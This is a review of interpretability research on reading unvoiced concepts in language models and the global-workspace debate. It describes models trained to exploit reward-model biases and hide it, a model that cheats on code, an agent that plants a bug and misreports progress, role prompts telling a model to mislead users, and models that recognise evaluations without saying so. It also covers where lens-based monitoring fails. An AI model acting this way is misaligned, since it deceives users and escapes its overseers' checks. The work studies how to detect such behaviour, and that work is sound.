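Marks and colleagues trained the second organism to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues used three kinds of prompt: unrelated ones ("What is 17 times 23?"), ones that touched on a bias (a request for a banana bread recipe) and questions about the model itself. For all three kinds, "reward" and "bias" consistently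 appeared in the top 25 at the start of the response. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

But the researchers knew what to look for. The top of the list consisted mostly of words expected at that position, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who didn't know about the hidden objective would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from among them. A baseline model would make this easier, but auditors don't always have one.

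The way researchers implant a fault also affects how easily it can be read. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used the logit lens on a model that followed a rule about price and brand. In four of five runs, the readout showed only the part about price. After retraining made the model more capable, the readout showed both parts in four of five runs. The clear results on two organisms are thus weak evidence of how visible an accidental fault would be.

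### The Assistant's reactions while it reads

Unvoiced words also appear in models without an implanted fault, and post-training changes where they appear. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its post-trained version a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol and no longer feeling pain. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the post-trained model's list included "safe" for a 1,000 mg dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for an 8,000 mg dose. The base model's list had words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

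The researchers found the same difference on ten prompts about hazards and nine in which a user mentions a bereavement. In both models, suitable reaction words appeared at the top of the lens during the reply, but in the post-trained model they tended to appear while it was still reading the user's message. The model then voices many of these reactions once its reply begins. The researchers suggest that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict what the user will write next, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its reply.

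In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of a reply that chose the option it had rejected. Right after this prefilled choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than in the base model or when the prefilled choice matched the model's preference. Yet the model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and never for the one it had preferred. It did object to other prefilled errors, arguing for a factual mistake or someone else's implausible preference only 3% of the time.

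When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but not when it was told that it was Claude. A high rank for "fictional" can therefore reflect role-play without any suspicion of a test.

A more speculative case comes from telling a model not to think about a concept while it copies a sentence. "Damn" appeared on 82% of trials in the post-trained model and 30% in the base model, but never when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret it as a reaction to failing to follow the instruction. However, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. The word could instead be a reaction to the instruction itself.

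### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training, which they applied to Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They let the model work on 10,000 tasks and cut each one off partway through. In some, it had already done something undesirable or was in a position to do so.
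2. They added a question inviting reflection, such as what the most honest next step would be.
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied them to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any other part of the transcript.

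*Locating Interpretable Internal States in Neural Networks with Averaged Gradients* then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In the fabrication test, the model had to write a progress report after seeing one of 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a bug and planted one. In the deception test, 100 system prompts gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. A user then asked an innocent question. A language model graded five responses per case from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

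After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the lens before the model replied. The researchers ablated the words of this kind that had increased most, 176 for the fabrication test and 63 for the deception test, in both versions of the model:

| Average dishonesty | Fabrication | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
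| Original model, ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Training on the reflections alone thus changed the model's behaviour even when nobody asked it to reflect. This might be ordinary transfer, since practice at writing about honesty could make a model more honest generally. The ablation tests the link between reports and actions more specifically. On fabrication, it reduced the difference between the trained and original models from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all the improvement depended on the implanted concepts.

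On deception, the ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive. The difference between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this remaining benefit depends on words outside their list or on changes the lens doesn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, much of the trained honesty bypasses the states the lens can identify.

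There is also a simpler reason why the new words appear before the reply. When the model writes a reflection, it attends to the earlier text, so training on reflections also changes how the model processes that text. This would happen in any transformer, with or without a special workspace. Training a second copy on the same reflections, paired with the wrong tasks, would show how much of the effect depends on linking a principle to its situation.

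The actions in these tests also resemble reports. In one test, the model has to give an account of past work. In the other, almost all of the improvement came from responses in which the model refused the hidden instruction and told the user about it. Neither test measures whether the trained model would plant fewer bugs.

### What a false-positive rate would require

The lens's false-positive rate for a state is the share of cases without that state in which the lens appears to show it. Measuring this rate requires cases known not to involve the state. The organisms come close to providing such cases, since their baselines showed almost none of the marked words, but each result comes from one kind of model and one chosen vocabulary.

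Gurnee and colleagues scored evaluation awareness by taking the lens probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting those of 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the results of natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unvoiced awareness. The score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3% of the time.

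When the state is rare, an AUC of this size can go with many false alarms. Suppose a threshold picked out 75% of the flagged positions and 25% of the others, which is roughly what such an AUC allows. It would raise about 23,600 alarms, of which about 150, or 0.6%, would be correct. An alarm counts as correct here if it agrees with another method of reading activations, which may itself be wrong.

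The score fell on average in all eleven sets of evaluations when the researchers rewrote the prompts to resemble real use, as it should. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides labels that don't come from reading activations. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the recognition in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the symbol's rate to below 1% on all the datasets in that comparison. The researchers then used a lens fitted to the original Qwen model to predict the symbol before the trained model began its reasoning. A result of 0.5 is chance:

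| Prompts | Anthropic's score | Best of 22 lens scores |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The best score compared a longer list of words about evaluation with words about deployment. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661. The researchers consider none of the methods reliable.

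The low result for Anthropic's score may have another cause. The symbol mostly followed cues that a prompt was a test question, such as a fixed answer format, and was weakly negatively related to suspicions about why someone was asking. The words "fictional" and "simulation" fit a staged story better than a multiple-choice exam. Evaluation awareness probably covers several states, each of which would need its own words and error rate.

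*DANGERLENS* (2026) studies dangerous content in safety-trained models, and its design helps limit over-interpretation. It uses 800 prompts, and blinded judges decide whether each word is relevant and what role it plays. The researchers then change one measurement choice at a time, such as replacing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, to check whether the result still holds.

### When no suspicious word appears

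A list with no signs of misbehaviour is weak evidence that a model is behaving well. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misbehaviour could become automatic and bypass the J-space, and that a plan whose main concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

The lens can also miss a fault when the prompts are unrelated to it. In the organism that cheated on code, it found nothing at any stage of training on prompts unrelated to coding. The researchers attribute this to the misbehaviour being specific to coding, but someone who checked only ordinary conversations would have approved the model.

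In another case, Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message about drinking vodka at night. According to the natural-language autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. An automated auditor using the Jacobian lens found no specifically Russian words before "vodka" and concluded that there was no such representation. The benchmark marked this conclusion wrong, but its answers came from the autoencoder's results, so either method could be at fault.

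*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) treats the absence of words related to falsity as evidence of belief. It counts how often these words appear in the lens after a prompt states something untrue. In the original model, they appeared much more often than usual. In a model trained to accept statements in its prompt, they appeared about as rarely after false statements as after true ones.

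The original model's result shows that the lens can find these words when a model rejects a statement, which makes their absence here more informative. But the training might have removed the label without removing the knowledge, just as "past" was missing from the list for a model that used the past tense correctly. Asking the trained model to check the statement and then reading the lens again would help show whether the model still represents the statement as false.

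## Replications and the claim of a shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues combine their results on reports, reasoning and unvoiced states into a single claim. They argue that language models have a small set of internal representations, which the J-space approximates, with five properties:

- The model can put them into words on request.
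- Instructions can bring a concept in or, less reliably, keep it out.
- The unspoken steps of the model's reasoning depend on them.
- Many different computations can use the same representation, such as the one for France.
- Most of the model's processing, including routine tasks, goes on without them.

The researchers built the lens to find the first property and then tested for the other four.

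They took the list from research on what people are conscious of, in the functional sense of being able to report it and act on it. They take no position on whether such states involve experience. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains why these properties occur together in people. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A driver who consciously notices a road sign can therefore read it aloud, remember it or change route. The workspace holds very little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

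Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture, and they don't claim that the whole theory applies to language models. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and it broadcasts in a single pass through the layers, without feedback loops. Gurnee and colleagues also say it is unclear whether concepts compete for the J-space as sharply as the theory requires.

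### Objections from the theory's authors

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the version of the theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long connections across the cortex form the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the parallel, including the limited capacity, the wide connections and the division between deliberate and routine processing. They also find it significant that training produced this arrangement without anyone designing it. They wrote the commentary while exchanging questions with Anthropic, which ran new experiments in response. The commentary therefore includes some of the replies to their objections, but it is less independent than an outside review.

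Dehaene and Naccache's main objection concerned ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds, amplifies itself and spreads widely. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only a brief local response, and a stimulus at the threshold sometimes has one effect and sometimes the other. They suggested giving the model inputs of graded strength to see whether the J-space responds in the same all-or-none way.

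The experiment with mixtures of two countries answers part of this objection, since the later layers switched abruptly from one country to the other. But a single steep nonlinear step would also produce an abrupt switch, without self-amplification or competition for limited space. The threshold test doesn't carry over exactly either, because a transformer computes the same activations every time it reads the same prompt, so the researchers could only compare different sentences. If each sentence has its own threshold, the same mixture will favour one country in some sentences and the other in the rest, even if the response to each sentence is entirely predictable.

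Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was too many, because most estimates for human working memory are three or four. The later count of about six unrelated words, with one or two at any layer, is closer to that range. Dehaene and Naccache remain unsure whether the two limits are of the same kind.

The largest remaining difference is recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, while a transformer processes each token in one pass. Dehaene and Naccache say the lack of loops may be partly offset because successive layers can act as successive steps and the model reads its own output as it writes. A transformer also has less need to sustain activity because attention can retrieve stored activations from earlier tokens, although this is different from activity that sustains itself.

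To test whether the J-space helps the model carry information across a delay, Anthropic used sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always comes last if "violin" comes first. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when many words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. This is what the theory predicts, but longer gaps may also make the task harder, and a harder task may be more sensitive to any damage. A control ablation with equally large effects on other tasks would help to separate these explanations.

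### Models that repeat their layers

In a preprint, Wang and Reid directly tested the role of recurrence using models that apply the same layers repeatedly. They studied Huginn-0125 and the four-pass model Ouro-2.6B. Huginn-0125 has 3.5 billion parameters and a repeating block of four layers, which they ran 16 times, with two ordinary layers before the block and two after. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, which runs its 64 layers once.

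They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer and fitted lenses to 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. A lens aimed at the final output failed on both looped models. On Ouro, it showed only punctuation during the first three passes, although lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful concepts from the second pass on. On Huginn, a lens worked only up to about two repeats before its target, so the main tests used four lenses with different targets.

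Wang and Reid then repeated eleven kinds of experiment from the original study. The table leaves out ablation:

| Test | Qwen, 27B | Ouro, 2.6B | Huginn, 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the item the model is about to name: new item in top five | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Inject a concept and ask about it: concept ranks first | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Assigned topic in the lens's top five: focus / control / suppress | 38 / 7 / 7% | 77 / 39 / 26% | 28 / 15 / 19% |
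| Ask for an absent concept: it appears in the lens's top five | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Swap an unspoken step: answer changes to match | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Use one swap for several questions: answer changes to match | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Language name in the lens: increase when the task needs it | 100 points | 25 points | 38 points |
| Line length in the lens: directly requested / never requested | 9 / 0% | 100 / 9% | 9 / 9% |
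| Width of the switch between two mixed inputs | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| List words present at once | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Concept present during a second task | 6 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 7 of 21 |

The swaps are the clearest successes. Qwen's result on the reuse test is close to the original 40%, and Ouro's is slightly lower, although Ouro is about a tenth of Qwen's size. Huginn's low scores on the reasoning tests are harder to interpret because it answered only 28% of the two-step questions correctly without any intervention.

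One of Huginn's errors does fit the workspace account. When prompted for the currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn output the euro, and words for Italy were almost absent from the decomposition of its activations. Ouro output the correct answer, the lira, and "Italy" became more frequent in its decomposition from one pass to the next. This is a single prompt, but the missing intermediate concept would explain Huginn's wrong answer.

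The most important failure was in the injection test. Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials, but none of 101 concepts ranked higher than 173rd in Qwen, and none of 97 reached the top 100 in Huginn. Wang and Reid suggest that a model can name an injected concept only if its training optimises the next-token prediction after every pass, as Ouro's did. However, Ouro is the only model in the study trained this way, and it also differs from the others in size, data and architecture.

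All three models failed to activate an absent concept on request. Requested concepts scored no better than matched foils (comparable concepts nobody had asked for), with differences of at most 0.01, and asking for a concept made no difference to its score. Wang and Reid attribute this to a blind spot in the lens. They argue that it can't show a concept unless the concept is currently affecting the next token, because an idle concept contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

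That explanation is doubtful, because the averaged Jacobian was computed from Wikipedia text before the test, so whether a concept is idle in the test prompt can't change it. In the test with an assigned topic, the lens also often showed a topic that Ouro had only been told to focus on. The lens would miss an idle concept if the model stored it along a different direction from the one it uses when preparing to mention the concept. But since the request made no difference, the models may not have represented the concept.

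The low capacities also depend on the method. When Wang and Reid decomposed the activations into lens vectors instead of ranking words, the counts rose to 2.0 for Qwen, 4.9 for Ouro and 3.6 for Huginn. They compare their results with a capacity of about 25 in the original study, but that figure counts lens vectors. A closer comparison is the roughly six unrelated list words in Sonnet 4.5, although the lists differed.

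### Recurrence without ignition

The looped models switched more gradually, although global workspace theory associates ignition with recurrence. A response exactly proportional to the mixture would give a switch width of 0.8, so Huginn's response, with a width of 0.76, is almost proportional. Qwen, which has no loops, switches abruptly. Further training on reasoning narrowed Ouro's switch from 0.55 to 0.20, so the architecture alone doesn't determine its width. At least in these models, repeating layers is neither necessary nor sufficient for an abrupt switch.

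Recurrence didn't produce self-sustaining content either. When Huginn had to name the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third repeat until the last. But Huginn receives its initial encoding of the prompt again at every repeat. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from the eighth repeat onwards, the median rank of the unspoken answers worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one repeat, and then to about chance. When they substituted another prompt's encoding, the output changed to that prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they did so only for the last few repeats.

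Huginn thus keeps "Tokyo" available by recomputing it repeatedly. Ouro also recomputes its concepts, but for a different reason. By the end of each pass, it converts them into a form suited to predicting the next token, so the next pass has to derive them again. In one example, "Italy" was readable in the second and third passes, but the averaged Jacobian between them didn't carry it across.

Wang and Reid conclude that looped models have a functional workspace. The swaps support this for Ouro, but the evidence for Huginn is mostly about naming. The study also doesn't show what recurrence contributes, because it has only one pretrained model of each type. Training matched models with and without loops would show this more clearly.

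### Reproductions on Qwen and Gemma

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, in the collection of invited responses by Dehaene and colleagues, is less formal than a paper. They fitted their lens to 25 passages of 128 tokens and describe some of their findings as preliminary. Besides the test on known intermediates, which gave mixed results, they repeated three workspace tests. Swapping an item the model was about to name had a weak but positive effect. Instructing the model to think about a concept had moderate success. When they compared the arrangement of lens vectors across layers, they found two or three overlapping bands in the middle of the network, less distinct than the single workspace band in Sonnet 4.5.

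Wang and Reid's swaps on the same model put the new item in the top five in 69% of trials, which seems stronger than a weak effect. The two groups used different amounts of text and different measures, so it isn't clear whether their results disagree. Nanda and his co-authors also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using only four passages. The lens did reasonably well on their tests, but they didn't check it closely.

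The researchers also found a new kind of content in their replication. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and these appeared in the lens when the context was ambiguous. In one example, the text "the drummer boy marched in line" ended with a line break, which suggested that it might be a song or poem. The phrases appeared there, followed by "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrases became much less common and the genre appeared earlier.

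To test whether these phrases affected the model's responses, the researchers steered against them on six prompts involving puns, rhymes or other wordplay, with 50 responses per prompt. The model recognised the wordplay less often. For instance, it treated "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. But ablating the phrases had little effect. Steering can push an activation well past the point where the phrase is absent, so the steering result could come from disruption, even though the responses remained coherent. If the effect is real, the J-space can contain words for an operation the model is performing as well as words for the subject of the text.

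There is less evidence on Gemma, mainly the single spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B and the role-filler tests on Gemma 3 12B, and neither covered all five properties. The case for a workspace in open models therefore depends mainly on Qwen, where swaps work fairly well but reports of injected concepts don't.

### A fact known but not volunteered

The preprint *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tests whether the lens can find knowledge that is missing from a model's answer. It uses a smaller model, Minerva-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. Davide and Collovà presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for between one and four facts. When they took the falsehood for granted and asked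 about something else, the model accepted it for 18.

In some of these cases, the true answer still ranked highly in the lens. Davide and Collovà examined 25 such cases and ablated the lens vector of the false word while the model wrote its answer. The model then gave the true answer in 11 of them. It never did so when they ablated a random direction, an unrelated word or the true word. Two annotators who didn't know which condition they were judging confirmed the result, with moderate to good agreement.

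The ablation shows that the true answer was available, but not that it was in a workspace. Removing the false word's lens vector lowers that word's score, so the model may just output the next most likely answer. Banning the false word from the output, without changing the activations, would show how often this happens. The researchers report similar success using the word's row of the unembedding matrix instead of the lens vector, so the result doesn't depend on averaged gradients.

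They contrast this with a probe for truth, which was 77% accurate at layer 10. Ablating the probe's direction never restored the right answer, so they conclude that the model doesn't use this information when it writes. But the comparison isn't fair. The probe's direction distinguishes true statements from false ones, so removing it might make the model less able to reject a falsehood, but there is little reason to expect it to produce the name of the right city. The successful ablations also covered different layers, 19 to 29.

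A second experiment used 124 pairs of prompts, each with a risky request and a safe control that differed in a few words. The model responded differently to the two prompts in only 22 pairs. It complied with both in 59 and refused both in the other 43, out of caution in 20 of these. For each prompt, Davide and Collovà compared the lens scores of words suggesting compliance with those of words suggesting caution. The difference between risky and safe prompts was statistically reliable in two of twelve categories.

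So the model sometimes distinguishes internally between prompts that produce the same behaviour. But Davide and Collovà go too far in saying that behaviour and internal readings disagree "in the common case". Identical behaviour on most pairs doesn't show that the model distinguished between the prompts internally, and in ten categories the lens provided no reliable evidence that it did.

### Does wide broadcast follow from the method?

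The workspace claim also depends on how lens vectors connect to the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that components in both earlier and later layers interact with lens vectors more broadly than with other representational vectors. They interpret this as a sign that many parts of the network write to and read from a common format. But some of this breadth could result from how they chose the vectors.

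A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each neuron in the later layers reads the activation along a direction r_k and writes its output along a direction o_k, and that its average slope is g_k. Leaving out attention, normalisation and paths through several neurons, the lens vector for a word with unembedding row w is:

v = w + g₁(o₁·w)r₁ + g₂(o₂·w)r₂ + …

The lens vector is partly made of the directions that later neurons read. If 100 neurons with perpendicular reading directions each contribute a term as long as w, and w is perpendicular to them all, the lens vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with each of those directions. A random vector in 4,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016. The lens vector would therefore look widely connected even if the neurons shared only an effect on the same word.

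The formula contains no weights from earlier layers, so it can't explain why those layers write to lens vectors more broadly. This makes the upstream result better evidence for a shared format. But training may lead earlier layers to write along any direction with a strong effect on the output, whether or not it corresponds to a word. To test this, researchers could replace the words' rows with random directions in the final space and multiply these by the same averaged Jacobian. If the resulting vectors were just as widely connected, the breadth would come from the Jacobian's strong directions rather than from words.

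The evidence from attention heads has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly and faithfully each head copies vectors from one position to another. Some heads copied lens vectors better, on average, than the corresponding heads copied other kinds of vectors. But the lens includes effects on later positions, which only attention can carry, so it favours directions that heads already copy. Repeating the measurement with a lens restricted to effects at the same position would largely avoid this bias.

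The reuse test is better evidence of broadcast because it measures behaviour, and a vector chosen for its effect on one word would not necessarily change the answers to several different questions.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Even if each lens vector has wide effects, the vectors may not belong to a single system. Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims in their invited response. The weakest is that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control which representations enter and what effects they have. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

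They accept the weakest claim and think the evidence for a stream is promising but incomplete. A model might, for example, have one set of accessible representations for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little interaction between them. The lens would find both because both affect words. The heads that copy lens vectors don't rule out separate sets, since the average could be high even if each head copies only some of the vectors. The limited capacity doesn't rule them out either, because the lens counts only concepts that match its vocabulary and may miss others in the same stream.

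The arithmetic example, in which 21 leads to 42 and then 49, shows one state influencing the next. In a unified stream, unrelated contents should also affect each other. There is some evidence of this from the experiment in which a model worked out a sum while concentrating on another concept, because the two interfered with each other. Butlin and colleagues add that no one has yet explained how information enters the workspace, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

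The claim that models have a global workspace is the strongest and the least supported. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space happens in separate modules, and without modules it isn't clear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace", but say it means less here than in the traditional theory. Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He leaves open whether this memory resembles a global workspace and is unconvinced by some of the structural details.

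### Stable effects as a rival explanation

Ostrow and colleagues' coherence theory suggests another reason lens lists look like the contents of a workspace. Averaging favours directions whose effects stay the same across tokens and texts, whatever their role in the model. The top words would then persist across nearby tokens because the method selects for stability. Global workspace theory also predicts persistent contents, so persistence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

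The looped-model study shows how strong this selection can be. In Qwen, the top word from the averaged Jacobian, taken 39 layers before the target, matched the model's actual next token only 2% of the time, yet "Italy" was still readable. Wang and Reid attribute this to cancellation, which leaves only a few directions over such a distance. This explains why the lens reveals "Italy" but not what the model does with it.

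The lens vectors stay the same, so selection for stability also can't explain why the contents change with the task, as they did when a question about grammar made "adjective" appear. It doesn't predict that swapping two animals will change the number of legs the model gives, either. Stability may determine which states the lens can find, but these results show that the model controls some of them and reasons with them.

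The rival account is more damaging to the claim that routine processing bypasses the J-space. Averaging would tend to remove the effects of fast-changing routine information, such as grammatical class, even if the model stored it in the same system as the concepts it reports. Ostrow and colleagues' proposed frequency-tuned lenses could test this on the passages where the ordinary lens shows no grammatical labels. If the labels appeared while the model was only continuing the text, and swapping them changed the next word, then the ordinary lens would be missing them because of the averaging, not because the model separates routine processing from the J-space.
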